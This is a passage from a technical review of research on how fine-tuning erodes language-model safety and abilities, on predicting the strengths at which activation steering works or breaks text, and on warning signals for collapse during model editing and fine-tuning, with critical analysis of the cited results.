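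The first four rows describe Qwen2.5 7B, and the worst case was the same in all three main models. Since a transformer's probabilities change continuously with its weights, some distance must be harmless even in the worst direction, but it is shorter than the smallest step tested. So no single distance is both safe in every direction and large enough to be useful as a limit.

The direction also determines which ability fails. Chen and colleagues compared training on code with hidden security flaws to training on secure code. The flat region for safety was much narrower along the insecure direction, but the flat region for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about equally wide along both directions.

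These curves track the model as its weights move in a straight line, in some cases far beyond where fine-tuning took them. One Alpaca run moved the weights by only 3.14, about an eightieth of the distance that noise of 0.003 moves them. The curve shows what would happen if the weights kept moving in the same direction, but longer training would probably change their direction.

### Is ordinary fine-tuning safe inside the flat region?

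Chen and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning preserves a model's abilities as long as it stays inside the flat region. They reason that training is meant to improve the model, so it should do no more harm than random noise. The official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B supports this. It lies 152 from the original, within the region's radius of 251, and the direction of its weight change behaved much like a random one. They also say that all the common fine-tuned models they measured lie inside the region, including a reasoning model that is 359 from its starting point, Qwen2.5-Math 7B. However, distances alone don't show which abilities a model kept.

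At equal distance, ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model more than random noise does, although Chen and colleagues describe random noise as an upper limit. The Alpaca curve already departs from the random one, but their experiments with a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model are a more direct test. They measured the model's loss on text like its original training data. Random noise over a distance of about 113 raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.13, while fine-tuning on ordinary web pages raised it to 4.90 at a distance of only about 1.1, in the units used in their tables.

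In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why noise can be a misleading guide to the harm from fine-tuning. If an ability depends on only 1,000 of the seven billion independent directions in weight space, a random change puts on average one seven-millionth of its squared length into those directions. For small changes, the damage grows with the squared distance along the sensitive directions, so random noise could be about 2,600 times as large as a change aimed at them before it did the same harm. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, and there is no reason to expect a gradient to have such a small component in those directions.

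Even a gradient that avoids the sensitive directions at first may not keep doing so. To second order, the change in the weights after training for a time t is

−tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the initial gradient and H is the matrix of curvatures of the fine-tuning loss. If g has no component along the sensitive directions but Hg does, the model moves along them in proportion to t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. On a plot, this would look like a flat region followed by a steep fall, without any break in the curve.

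Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their proof assumes this link between the gradient and the sensitive directions, and applies only early in training. Calculating the link in real models takes too much computing, so they instead estimated the sensitive directions from 100 safe answers and measured how strongly each fine-tuned model's weight change overlapped with them. When they trained all the weights of two small models, the datasets that harmed safety most mostly had a larger overlap than the harmless ones. The relationship was unclear for LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the full weights. Every dataset, including the harmless ones, made the models' answers somewhat more harmful.

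*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with LoRA changed the shape of the loss landscape around the model by about 13% on harmful content and 72% on general data, and concludes that the safety-related structure survives fine-tuning. That may make safety easier to restore, but a model can still move to an unsafe point in a loss landscape whose shape has hardly changed.

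### What smoothing guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every direction, including the worst. It applies to a smoothed score: the average score of many copies of a model, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights. If the smoothed score is p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, the smoothed score afterwards is at least

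Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Averaging over noise makes this guarantee possible because it blurs any cliff in the score into a slope of limited steepness. With their example values of σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Distance moved | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible smoothed score | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

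The guarantee has almost vanished at a distance of 0.01, although the noise has a length of 251. This is because a bound that covers the worst direction has to be based on the size of the noise along a single direction. That size is typically only 0.003, since the total length is spread over seven billion dimensions.

Even the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues list moved the weights by 0.071, seven times as far as the bound allows. One Alpaca run moved them by 3.14. To guarantee a smoothed score of just 50% after that run, σ would have to be about 2.5, roughly 800 times larger, and the model would still have to score 90% under that much noise. The bound also concerns noisy copies of the model, so it does not directly protect a fine-tuned model that a developer uses without noise. The bound is correct, but at present it has no practical use as a limit on fine-tuning.

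### Anchoring fine-tuning to a safe direction

If direction matters more than distance, a natural remedy is to restrict the direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and call the result the alignment direction. They compared how far three models could move along it, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before safety failed:

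| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Harmful direction | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction. AsFT therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

where Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

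Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to classify news articles, with some harmful examples mixed into the data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 46.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% after AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 83.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 82.8% with AsFT. Without harmful examples, the unsafe shares were 2.4% and 1.6%, so the experiment is strong evidence that AsFT protects against contaminated data but little evidence about its effect when the data is clean. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked well, and accuracy fell above 10.

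It is less clear that the alignment direction explains the benefit. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly all of a typical weight change is at right angles to any one direction, so penalising movement at right angles to the alignment direction may mostly limit the total distance moved. Yang and colleagues found that penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not help, but there may have been very little such movement to penalise. They also compared AsFT with Lisa, which limits how far the weights drift. Averaged over five levels of contamination, the unsafe share was 14.5% with Lisa and 4.1% with AsFT. This favours their explanation, but Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways too. Applying the AsFT penalty to the whole weight change would better test whether the direction matters.

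Adding safe examples to the training data can also keep a model in the safe region. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2 complied with 95% of harmful requests after training on harmful examples alone, but with only 0.2% when they added an equal number of safe ones.

### Making the flat region wider

Developers could instead make the model more tolerant of weight changes before anyone fine-tunes it. Chen and colleagues did this by adding fresh noise to the weights at every step of pretraining, calculating the gradient for the noisy weights, and applying it to the clean ones. They compared this with sharpness-aware training, which uses an approximately worst-case change instead of a random one, and with a form of dropout that adds noise to the activations. The table gives the GPT-2 model's loss on the kind of text it was pretrained on, before and after changes to its weights. The fine-tuning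 used web pages.

| Pretraining method | No change | Noise, distance 394 | Fine-tuning, distance 1.1 | Fine-tuning, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 4.90 | 8.53 |
| Noise on the weights | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 6.69 |
| Sharpness-aware | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 8.26 |
| Mild dropout | 3.06 | 4.97 | 6.73 | 10.42 |

Training with noise on the weights greatly reduced forgetting but slightly raised the loss at the start. The model also learned the new task of following instructions about as quickly as a model trained without noise.

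The other rows don't fit the claim that tolerance to noise leads directly to less forgetting. A model trained with mild dropout tolerated more noise than one trained ordinarily, but forgot more during fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware training gave less tolerance than adding noise to the weights, but did slightly better at the shorter fine-tuning distance. A wider flat region can help, but its width under random noise doesn't reliably predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues have not tried their method on a larger model than this one.

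The batch size during pretraining also affects the width. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The loss curve along a random direction widened early in training. Later, small batches made it wider, while large batches led to a lower loss. They attribute this to randomness in the gradient, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. Lowering the learning rate late in pretraining should then narrow the region, which agrees with the rise in sharpness that Rofin and colleagues observed. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training to reach a lower loss. Given the trade-off they describe, that schedule would give up some of the width that might protect the model during later fine-tuning.

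## Predicting the limit of steering before steering

Calculating the usable range in advance could let an experimenter find a model's limit without breaking it. The experimenter would need to predict both the strength at which the target effect begins and the strength at which the output collapses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) shows why one rule of thumb isn't enough for all steering directions. One direction, for coffee's effects on health, worked well at a coefficient of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. Other directions did nothing until the coefficient reached 10 or more.

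Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output stops depending on the prompt as the steering strength α grows, so steering has a limit. Their proof doesn't give the α at which a particular model's text breaks down.

### A budget for a single neuron

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to predict that point, and it covers the simplest kind of steering vector. The neurons of an MLP are the entries in its long vector of activations. Each neuron multiplies one column of the matrix W by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Liu uses this column as the steering vector v and replaces the stream r with r + tv, where t is the dose.

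The coherence budget is

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

The budget B = |r|/|v| is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the stream. The length of v comes from the weights and the length of r from running the model once on ordinary text, so calculating B requires no steering. Dividing the dose t by the budget gives g = t/B, the length of the added vector relative to the stream. If r has length 60 and v has length 2, the budget is 30, and a dose of 45 gives g = 1.5.

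Later layers respond mainly to the stream's direction, so Liu measures how closely the steered stream points along v. This alignment is the cosine of the angle between them: 0 at right angles and 1 in the same direction. For most neurons, v is almost at right angles to r, so r and tv are the short sides of a right triangle and the steered stream is the hypotenuse. In units of the original stream's length, the sides are 1 and g, which gives the same formula as for the component along an ordinary steering vector:

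alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

At g = 0.31, the alignment is 0.31/√1.096, or 0.30. At g = 1.5, it is 1.5/√3.25, or 0.83. Measurements in six models matched the formula almost exactly, apart from a few neurons whose vectors were not initially at right angles to the stream. These measurements confirm the geometry but don't show how the model's behaviour changes.

Liu defines two alignments for behaviour: the trigger, at which the target behaviour appears, and the ceiling, at which the output collapses. The control window is the range between them. If a neuron's ceiling comes before its trigger, the window is closed, and no dose produces the behaviour in coherent text. Liu acknowledges that this is close to a definition, so the framework is informative only if an experimenter can predict the trigger or the ceiling.

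A neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B gives a simple example. When the model completes sums such as "a + b =", it adds correctly at low doses but multiplies once the alignment reaches about 0.3. The output starts to break down at about 0.75 and collapses near 0.84. Measured in budgets, the usable window runs from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the largest usable dose is roughly five times the smallest. Ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets, never made the model multiply.

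The measured onset strength also depends on how much text the experimenter reads. The multiplied answer never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, and first appeared at the eighth token. Another neuron, in Qwen3-4B, makes the model answer English questions in Chinese. At an alignment of 0.28, the model switched to Chinese at the first token, but at 0.20 it took 96 tokens. An experimenter who reads only short answers would therefore overestimate the onset strength.

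### How well the budget predicts collapse

Liu measured how many budgets a model tolerates by picking 24 random neurons in each of several models and raising the dose until the text became highly repetitive. The participation ratio in the table is roughly the number of dimensions over which the residual stream's length is spread.

| Model | Average collapse dose, in budgets | Participation ratio |
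|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.79 | 184 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 1.1 |

Seven models collapsed at similar average doses, but the collapse dose varied more between individual neurons. In the Qwen and Llama models, its standard deviation across neurons was 29% to 37% of the average.

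Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its participation ratio of 1.1. Almost all of the stream's length lies in one dimension, so a push that is small relative to the whole stream can overwhelm the other dimensions, which do most of the computation. A rough calculation supports this. Under the usual formula for the ratio, a value of 1.1 means that the other dimensions together have about 22% of the stream's length. A push of 0.31 budgets is then about 1.4 times as long as everything outside the dominant dimension, close to the ratio at which the other models collapse.

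However, Gemma is the only fragile model in the sample. Across all eight models, the correlation between the participation ratio and the collapse dose was 0.67, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Phi has the second-lowest ratio but tolerates about as large a dose as Qwen3-4B. The ratio might identify another model like Gemma in advance, but it doesn't give a precise limit for other models.

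Liu then predicted the effects of steering 15 new safety-related neurons in five models before steering any of them. Fourteen of the predictions included a ceiling, and the average error was 0.14 on the alignment scale. The average error was about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

Predicting 0.83 for every neuron outside Gemma and 0.30 for every neuron in Gemma would have given the same average error of 0.14. The test therefore supports measuring the dose in budgets, but not Liu's further adjustments for model and depth.

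Near the ceiling, a modest error in alignment means a large error in dose. If the predicted ceiling is 0.83 and the true ceiling is 0.69, the model collapses at 0.95 budgets instead of 1.5. All six errors larger than 0.10 were in the dangerous direction, with the model collapsing at a lower dose than predicted, although Liu later traced one of them to a measurement mistake. The worst case was a neuron near the end of Qwen3-4B, where the predicted ceiling was 0.74 but the model collapsed at an alignment of 0.27, which corresponds to about a quarter of the predicted dose.

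Liu also predicted whether each window would be open or closed, and was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Always guessing "open" would have been right in 10. The estimated trigger was 0.45 for nearly every neuron, so Liu predicted "closed" for the two Gemma neurons and "open" for almost all the others.

The framework also doesn't predict collapse entirely in advance. Finding the budget requires no steering, but Liu had to make neurons collapse to measure how many budgets a model tolerates. For an unfamiliar model, that number could be anywhere from 0.31 to 1.79 based on results so far, nearly a sixfold range. Breaking two dozen neurons in a private copy of a model takes little compute, and their average is a reasonable first estimate for thousands of other neurons. But that estimate is extrapolated from observed collapses, and neurons vary enough to need a wide safety margin.

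Liu expects the same framework to hold for ordinary steering vectors but hasn't tested it on them. Experiments by Bodin and colleagues suggest that it would need another term. Their vectors for Tülu 3 had the same length and layer, and therefore the same budget, but at the same dose one refusal vector ruined almost every answer while another did almost no harm. The budget therefore can't predict which of these vectors will ruin the model's answers.

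### Feature neighbours and the onset of the effect

Predicting the trigger has proved harder. Liu tried to use the model's response to weak doses, up to 0.45 budgets, to identify the neurons that control a behaviour. The average response was 0.16 for known controlling neurons in a Qwen model and 0.13 for random neurons at the same depth, too small a difference to be useful.

*Look Before You Steer* instead uses the layout of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions are called features, and many seem to represent something recognisable, such as coffee or refusal. An experimenter can steer the model by adding one feature's direction to its activations.

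The researchers chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and tried coefficients from 0.25 to 20. They defined the onset as the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least ten percentage points. They also calculated each feature's neighbour density, the average cosine between its direction and the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary. This calculation needs only the autoencoder's weights.

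Features with many close neighbours generally needed less strength to reach onset. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and onset, where −1 means that onset always fell as density rose. The last column shows how well a formula using density and two related measures predicted the size of the onset for features that weren't used to fit it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

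| Model and layer | Correlation, features that reached onset | Correlation, all features | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.288 | −0.206 | 0.068 |
| Same, with a larger dictionary | −0.435 | −0.394 | −0.005 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.512 | −0.222 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.546 | −0.523 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.327 | −0.258 | −0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.188 | −0.188 | – |
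| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.220 | −0.220 | – |

The proposed explanation is that a push along one feature also moves the stream along its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, a push of 10 along one moves the stream by 4 along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. In the larger Gemma model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. But the researchers defined that direction as the average of their selected features, so a feature surrounded by others from this set would probably score highly anyway.

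The second column of correlations is more relevant for prediction because the first leaves out features that never reached the onset, and an experimenter can't know in advance which features those will be. Including them weakens the correlation at layer 22 from −0.512 to −0.222. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation is close to zero among the features that responded, and including the rest changes it to +0.275, the opposite of the expected sign.

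Neighbour density can therefore help an experimenter decide which features to try first, but not which coefficient to use. In the best case, the formula ranked an easily steered feature above a hard one 82% of the time, but it explained almost none of the variation in onset. The paper attributes the poor fit to the coarse grid of coefficients. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, 87 of the 100 features had an onset of 2, 3 or 5, which leaves little variation to predict. A finer grid might give a better result, but for now an experimenter would do about as well starting every feature at the same coefficient as using the formula to choose one.

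These results also concern only the onset. Before calculating refusal rates, the researchers discarded degenerate text, which made up about 24% of the outputs at layer 20. They didn't test whether neighbour density predicts which features produced that text. A feature with a low onset might also collapse at a low coefficient, and its usable range would then be no wider than any other feature's.

The researchers excluded layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model from their main analysis because steering there made so much of the output collapse. They say the residual stream's larger norm at that layer made each coefficient stronger. This conflicts with the paper's formula, which adds α times the feature's direction without multiplying by the stream's norm. If the direction has unit norm, as is usual, the highest coefficient gives a relative strength of 0.27 at layer 22 and only 0.11 at layer 24.

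If the software did multiply by the stream's length, the relative strength would be the same at both layers. But a typical onset of 3 would then mean a push three times as long as the stream, well beyond the point at which Liu's neurons made models collapse. Neither reading gives layer 24 a larger relative dose. Until the scaling is clear, we can't tell from this comparison why the later layer broke down on this grid.

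### Predicting the size of the effect and its side effects

Other measurements on the unsteered model predict how much a steering vector can achieve. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, and records how often the top token is already the right answer. In five models, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 sets of simple questions with two possible answers.

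The score also helps with choosing the layer. Steering Gemma 2 2B from "London" to "Paris" worked at the late layer selected using the score and had no effect at the middle layer. But the strong correlation appeared only when the question sets had the same format. Across more varied sets, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The method also requires one-token answers, so it can't yet predict how steering will affect qualities such as politeness over a long text.

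*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work better when the activations of the positive and negative examples used to build the vector are clearly separate. Like the logit lens score, this separation helps predict the target effect, but a vector that works well can still break the text at a higher dose.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) comes closer to predicting damage. Duan steered four models with 300 features each, at a coefficient of 1, and counted how many other features changed at a later layer. Statistics calculated before steering predicted this count with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63. In GPT-2, steering with features that had more close neighbours changed more of the other features, with a correlation of 0.47. Having more close neighbours, which lowers the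 onset in Gemma, may therefore also increase side effects, although no one has measured both in the same model.

The best predictor differed between models, so an experimenter would have to identify it for each model. In GPT-2, features that Duan predicted to be clean caused fewer side effects for their size at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage shrank at 2. Duan motivates the predictors with a linear approximation that holds for small interventions, so they may be least reliable near a collapse.

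### Setting the strength for each prompt

The right strength varies between prompts, so some methods calculate it for each one. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest coefficient that keeps an activation within the range of examples that show the target behaviour. The method reduces the activations of these examples to a few dimensions and measures distance scaled by their spread in each direction. The boundary is the distance that contains 95% of the examples.

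In one dimension, suppose the examples average 10 and the boundary is at 14. If the current activation is 4 and the vector adds 3 per unit of α, the largest permitted α is 10/3, or about 3.3. If the activation is already at 12, the largest permitted α is about 0.67. With several dimensions, the limit is the larger solution of a quadratic equation, which the software can solve at every token. If no α brings the activation inside the boundary, the method uses the α that brings it closest.

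Vogels and colleagues compared their method with MERA, an earlier method that moves activations to a fixed point along the steering vector. On one set of open-ended prompts, MERA made Gemma 2 2B collapse. It produced the target behaviour in 1% of the cases that previously lacked it, with a perplexity of 18.1. Their method reached 92% with a perplexity of 7.9, and ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient reached 93% with a perplexity of 6.9. They attribute the collapse to MERA's larger average coefficient, 0.28, compared with 0.12 for their method. But on another set, the average coefficients were 0.28 for MERA and 0.33 for their method, and both produced fluent text.

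The experiments show that the rule often gives a good compromise, but they don't test whether its boundary predicts collapse. Testing this would require pushing activations increasingly far past the boundary and recording where the text breaks down. When Vogels and colleagues allowed slightly larger distances in a separate test, the target effect tended to improve a little, which suggests that the boundary is conservative and the usable range extends beyond it.

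Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, also reduce or withdraw steering when a prompt is unlike the data used to build the intervention. They give each prompt a score for how unusual its activation is and find the share r of reference prompts with a lower score. They then multiply the steering strength by

min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

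where p is the point at which they begin to reduce it. With p = 0.9, a prompt that is more unusual than 80% of the reference prompts gets full strength, one at 95% gets half, and one that is more unusual than all of them gets none. A second factor weakens the push when the activation already points towards the desired behaviour.

They built their intervention from questions about truthfulness and tested it on the MMLU exam and school mathematics, where accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered models. A simpler version of the gate also protected these scores with three other steering methods, but it lowered scores on the truthfulness test by 1.8 to 4.5 points across all four methods.

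This is good evidence that the gate limits capability loss on unrelated prompts, but Dalili and colleagues report no test of it as a predictor of collapse. The gate protects the mathematics questions by steering them less, but a familiar prompt still gets the full strength, even if that strength is too high. The gate's value is fixed at the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't change if the text starts to degrade later.

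Another approach finds the limit by trial. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) describes a search that generates text at different strengths and rejects any output that repeats itself or shows no sign of ending. The search first finds a strength that generally works, then looks for the largest acceptable strength for each sample. This adapts the limit to the prompt, but the model has to produce some failed outputs first, which a prediction should prevent.

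Reading only the start of an answer reduces the compute such a search needs. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts and labelled 1.4 million answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer addressing the prompt coherently). They then trained a classifier to predict the label from up to six tokens at the start of an answer, by comparing the model's activations on those tokens with and without steering at several layers.

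For concepts in the training data, the classifier scored about 0.80 on macro-F1, which averages over the three outcomes and equals 1 for perfect prediction. For new concepts it scored about 0.72. Over-steering was the easiest outcome to predict. This is the most direct test of predicting failure across many concepts. Fan and colleagues also used the classifier to find nearly the best strength while generating far less text, and it can stop a bad answer after a few tokens. But it needs activations from a model that is already being steered at the strength in question, so it can't be used to calculate a limit from the unsteered model.

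## Watching for warnings while training or editing

Limits calculated in advance are only rough, but someone who fine-tunes or edits a model can also measure it along the way and stop if something looks wrong. This requires a warning signal, which is a quantity that changes early enough to stop before a collapse and does not show the same change in runs that end well. Detecting a collapse once the model has already lost its abilities is much easier than warning of one.

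False alarms can make even an accurate warning signal unhelpful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs would collapse, and a signal goes off in 90% of those and 10% of the others. It goes off in 45 runs that would collapse and 95 that wouldn't, so about two in three alarms are false.

A useful signal also has to predict forgetting better than the training settings do, since the experimenter already knows those. Runs at higher learning rates usually forget more, so in a sweep over learning rates, anything that grows with the rate will correlate with forgetting.

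### When detection is enough

Detecting damage is enough if the experimenter can go back to an undamaged copy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a system that did this while pretraining a model with 375 billion parameters, whose loss was normally about 0.9. The software saved the model about every 250 steps. Every half hour, a program checked the recent losses for ten steps in a row above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last copy saved before the trouble began.

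Restarting from the last saved copy didn't always go back far enough. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped to about 18, and the run restarted from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Training got past this point only after it restarted from step 196,000. The copy from step 199,500 was apparently already heading for a spike even though its loss looked normal, so some much older copies are worth keeping too.

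An experimenter who edits facts can do the same by keeping the old weights until the edited model passes its tests. Running a full set of tests after every edit or every few hundred training steps takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for measurements that need less.

### Perplexity after an edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed perplexity as a cheap test. They used several editing methods, including ROME, to make thousands of separate edits, each to a fresh copy of a model, and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Most ROME edits hardly changed it, but a few raised it enormously. One edit took Llama 2 7B from 37 to 9,613. With a perplexity of 1,000 as the cutoff for collapse, single ROME edits broke GPT-J in 85 cases, GPT2-XL in 77 and Llama 2 7B in 21. (The same team later traced such cases to mismatched keys in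 ROME's code.)

They then checked whether perplexity could stand in for task scores. They made 23 edited versions of each model, with perplexities from near normal to about 50,000, and tested them on three to six tasks. Higher perplexity correlated with lower scores on every task, but more weakly on two question-answering tasks, because those scores had already fallen to the level of guessing while perplexity was still fairly low.

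The next table compares Llama 2 7B before and after 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, and shows how much damage a moderate rise in perplexity can hide.

| | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37 | 100 | – |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68% | 49% | 0% |
| Natural Questions (written answers) | 18.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

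By the cutoff of 1,000, this model hadn't collapsed, but it could answer almost none of the Natural Questions.

Perplexity can't warn of a collapse caused by a single edit, because there is no intermediate state to measure. For longer sequences of edits, Yang and colleagues measured perplexity after every edit but reported task scores only for the final models, so their results don't show which changed first. They also defined collapse by a perplexity cutoff, and the table suggests that some abilities fail well before perplexity reaches it. Perplexity therefore detects severe damage reliably and with little computation, but the study doesn't establish it as a warning signal.

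### Entropy of the generated text

Entropy measures how varied the words in a text are, so it is low when a model repeats itself. It is −Σ p log p, where p is each word's share of the text. A text that uses 50 words equally often has an entropy of 3.9 nats, and one that repeats a single word has an entropy of zero. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues calculated a similar score from ten texts written by each edited model. A low score can reveal repetition only after it has begun.

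Entropy can also miss a collapse. Yang and colleagues compared two edits to GPT2-XL. Changing the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and lowered accuracy on PIQA from 71% to 55%. Moving Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto changed neither. But the entropy scores of the two models' texts, based on pairs and triples of words, differed by only 5% (612 and 643), because the broken model's nonsense was nearly as varied as the other model's text. A check on unrelated facts was even more misleading, giving the broken model a perfect score and the working one zero.

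### Checking an edit before keeping it

In factual editing, the size of the update is more useful than either measure because it can be checked before the edit takes effect. ROME calculates the whole change to the weight matrix in advance, so a program can compare its size with that of a typical update and reject it if it is far too large. In the original ROME, edits that disabled the model had much larger updates than normal edits, so a cutoff could separate the two.

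Gupta and colleagues plotted thousands of single edits by update size and text entropy. The edits formed two clusters, and the likely disabling edits were in the one with large updates. Gupta and colleagues didn't report how many harmless edits a given cutoff would reject. However, a false alarm does little harm, since the experimenter loses only one new fact and can try to insert it with another method.

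This check can't stop damage that builds up over many edits. With the repaired version of ROME, updates grew smoothly over thousands of edits while the model slowly got worse. A program that compares each update with recent ones will accept larger and larger updates, and may never reject any. Comparing each update with the first hundred avoids this problem, but the experimenter then has to know how much growth the model can tolerate.

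### The failed search for an alarm in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has no such checkpoint, because the damage comes from many ordinary steps. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the statistics from training on the new task, without testing any older abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and three measures of how far the weights had moved, each in absolute and relative terms: the sum of the absolute changes, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any single weight. None of these differed noticeably between settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and settings that didn't.

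This is strong evidence against relying on the most convenient warning signs. The runs had very different outcomes, and a measure that can't tell those runs apart is unlikely to detect milder damage.

The failure also makes sense because all three measures of movement ignore direction. Suppose one run changes a model's three weights by 3, 4 and 0, and another changes them by 0, 4 and 3. In both runs, the changes sum to 7, the distance is 5 and the largest change is 4. If an older ability depends only on the first weight, only the first run damages it. The loss on the new task has a similar weakness, since Rofin and colleagues found that models with equal training loss could differ in how much they had forgotten.

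Combining these measures, or taking them layer by layer, might still work. Joshi and colleagues call how to find an alarm an important open question. Any alarm would have to work quickly, because catastrophic forgetting begins early in training.

In the meantime, they recommend testing a few older abilities. Their nine groups of tests make 84 possible sets of three. On the chemistry task, 23 of these sets gave the same best run as all nine groups, for both training methods. They chose one of the 23, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, and it also gave the same best runs as all nine groups on the other two tasks. A small set works because most older abilities rose and fell together.

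Joshi and colleagues used these tests to choose between trained models. Using the same tests during a run would detect forgetting, but could also lead researchers to stop too soon, because a lower score doesn't distinguish knowledge the model has lost from knowledge it has only stopped showing. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples restored abilities that seemed lost.

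### Changes in activations and predictions

Rotation of the residual stream is a more promising candidate because it reflects direction. In one model that Rofin and colleagues studied closely, runs at different learning rates already differed in rotation during the first steps, when their training losses were still similar. But the experimenter sets the learning rate and doesn't need rotation to detect it. A better test, which Rofin and colleagues didn't run, would check whether early rotation predicts later forgetting across runs that share a learning rate but use different data.

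Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, came closer to a proper test using the model's predictions. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model with 32 combinations of learning rate and training data, always including some "anchor" text (general instructions intended to preserve older abilities). At step 20 they measured how far the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on anchor text had moved from its original value, and at step 150 they measured accuracy on the MMLU exam. Runs with a larger entropy change at step 20 tended to have lower accuracy at step 150 (correlation −0.617).

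A correlation of this size accounts for 38% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little for a reliable warning. The reported p-value is 0.014, but with 32 runs it should be about 0.0002. A value of 0.014 would fit about 15 runs, so the result may be based on fewer than 32. The runs also differed in learning rate and data, and either could have affected both entropy and accuracy. Without an MMLU score at step 20, we can't tell whether entropy changed before the loss of ability or along with it.

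Wu and colleagues chose entropy because it takes less computation than KL divergence. KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus the fine-tuned model's entropy, and calculating the cross-entropy requires running the original model as well. In their experiments, entropy changed about 1.5 times as much as cross-entropy. But entropy can stay the same even when the model's predictions change a lot. If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and fine-tuning swaps them, the entropy is unchanged while the KL divergence is 1.76 nats.

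The training method uses the signal to adjust training rather than stop it. The further entropy moves from its original value, the more weight the method gives to the anchor text. This suits a weak signal better than an alarm does, because a false reading only shifts more of the training toward old material.

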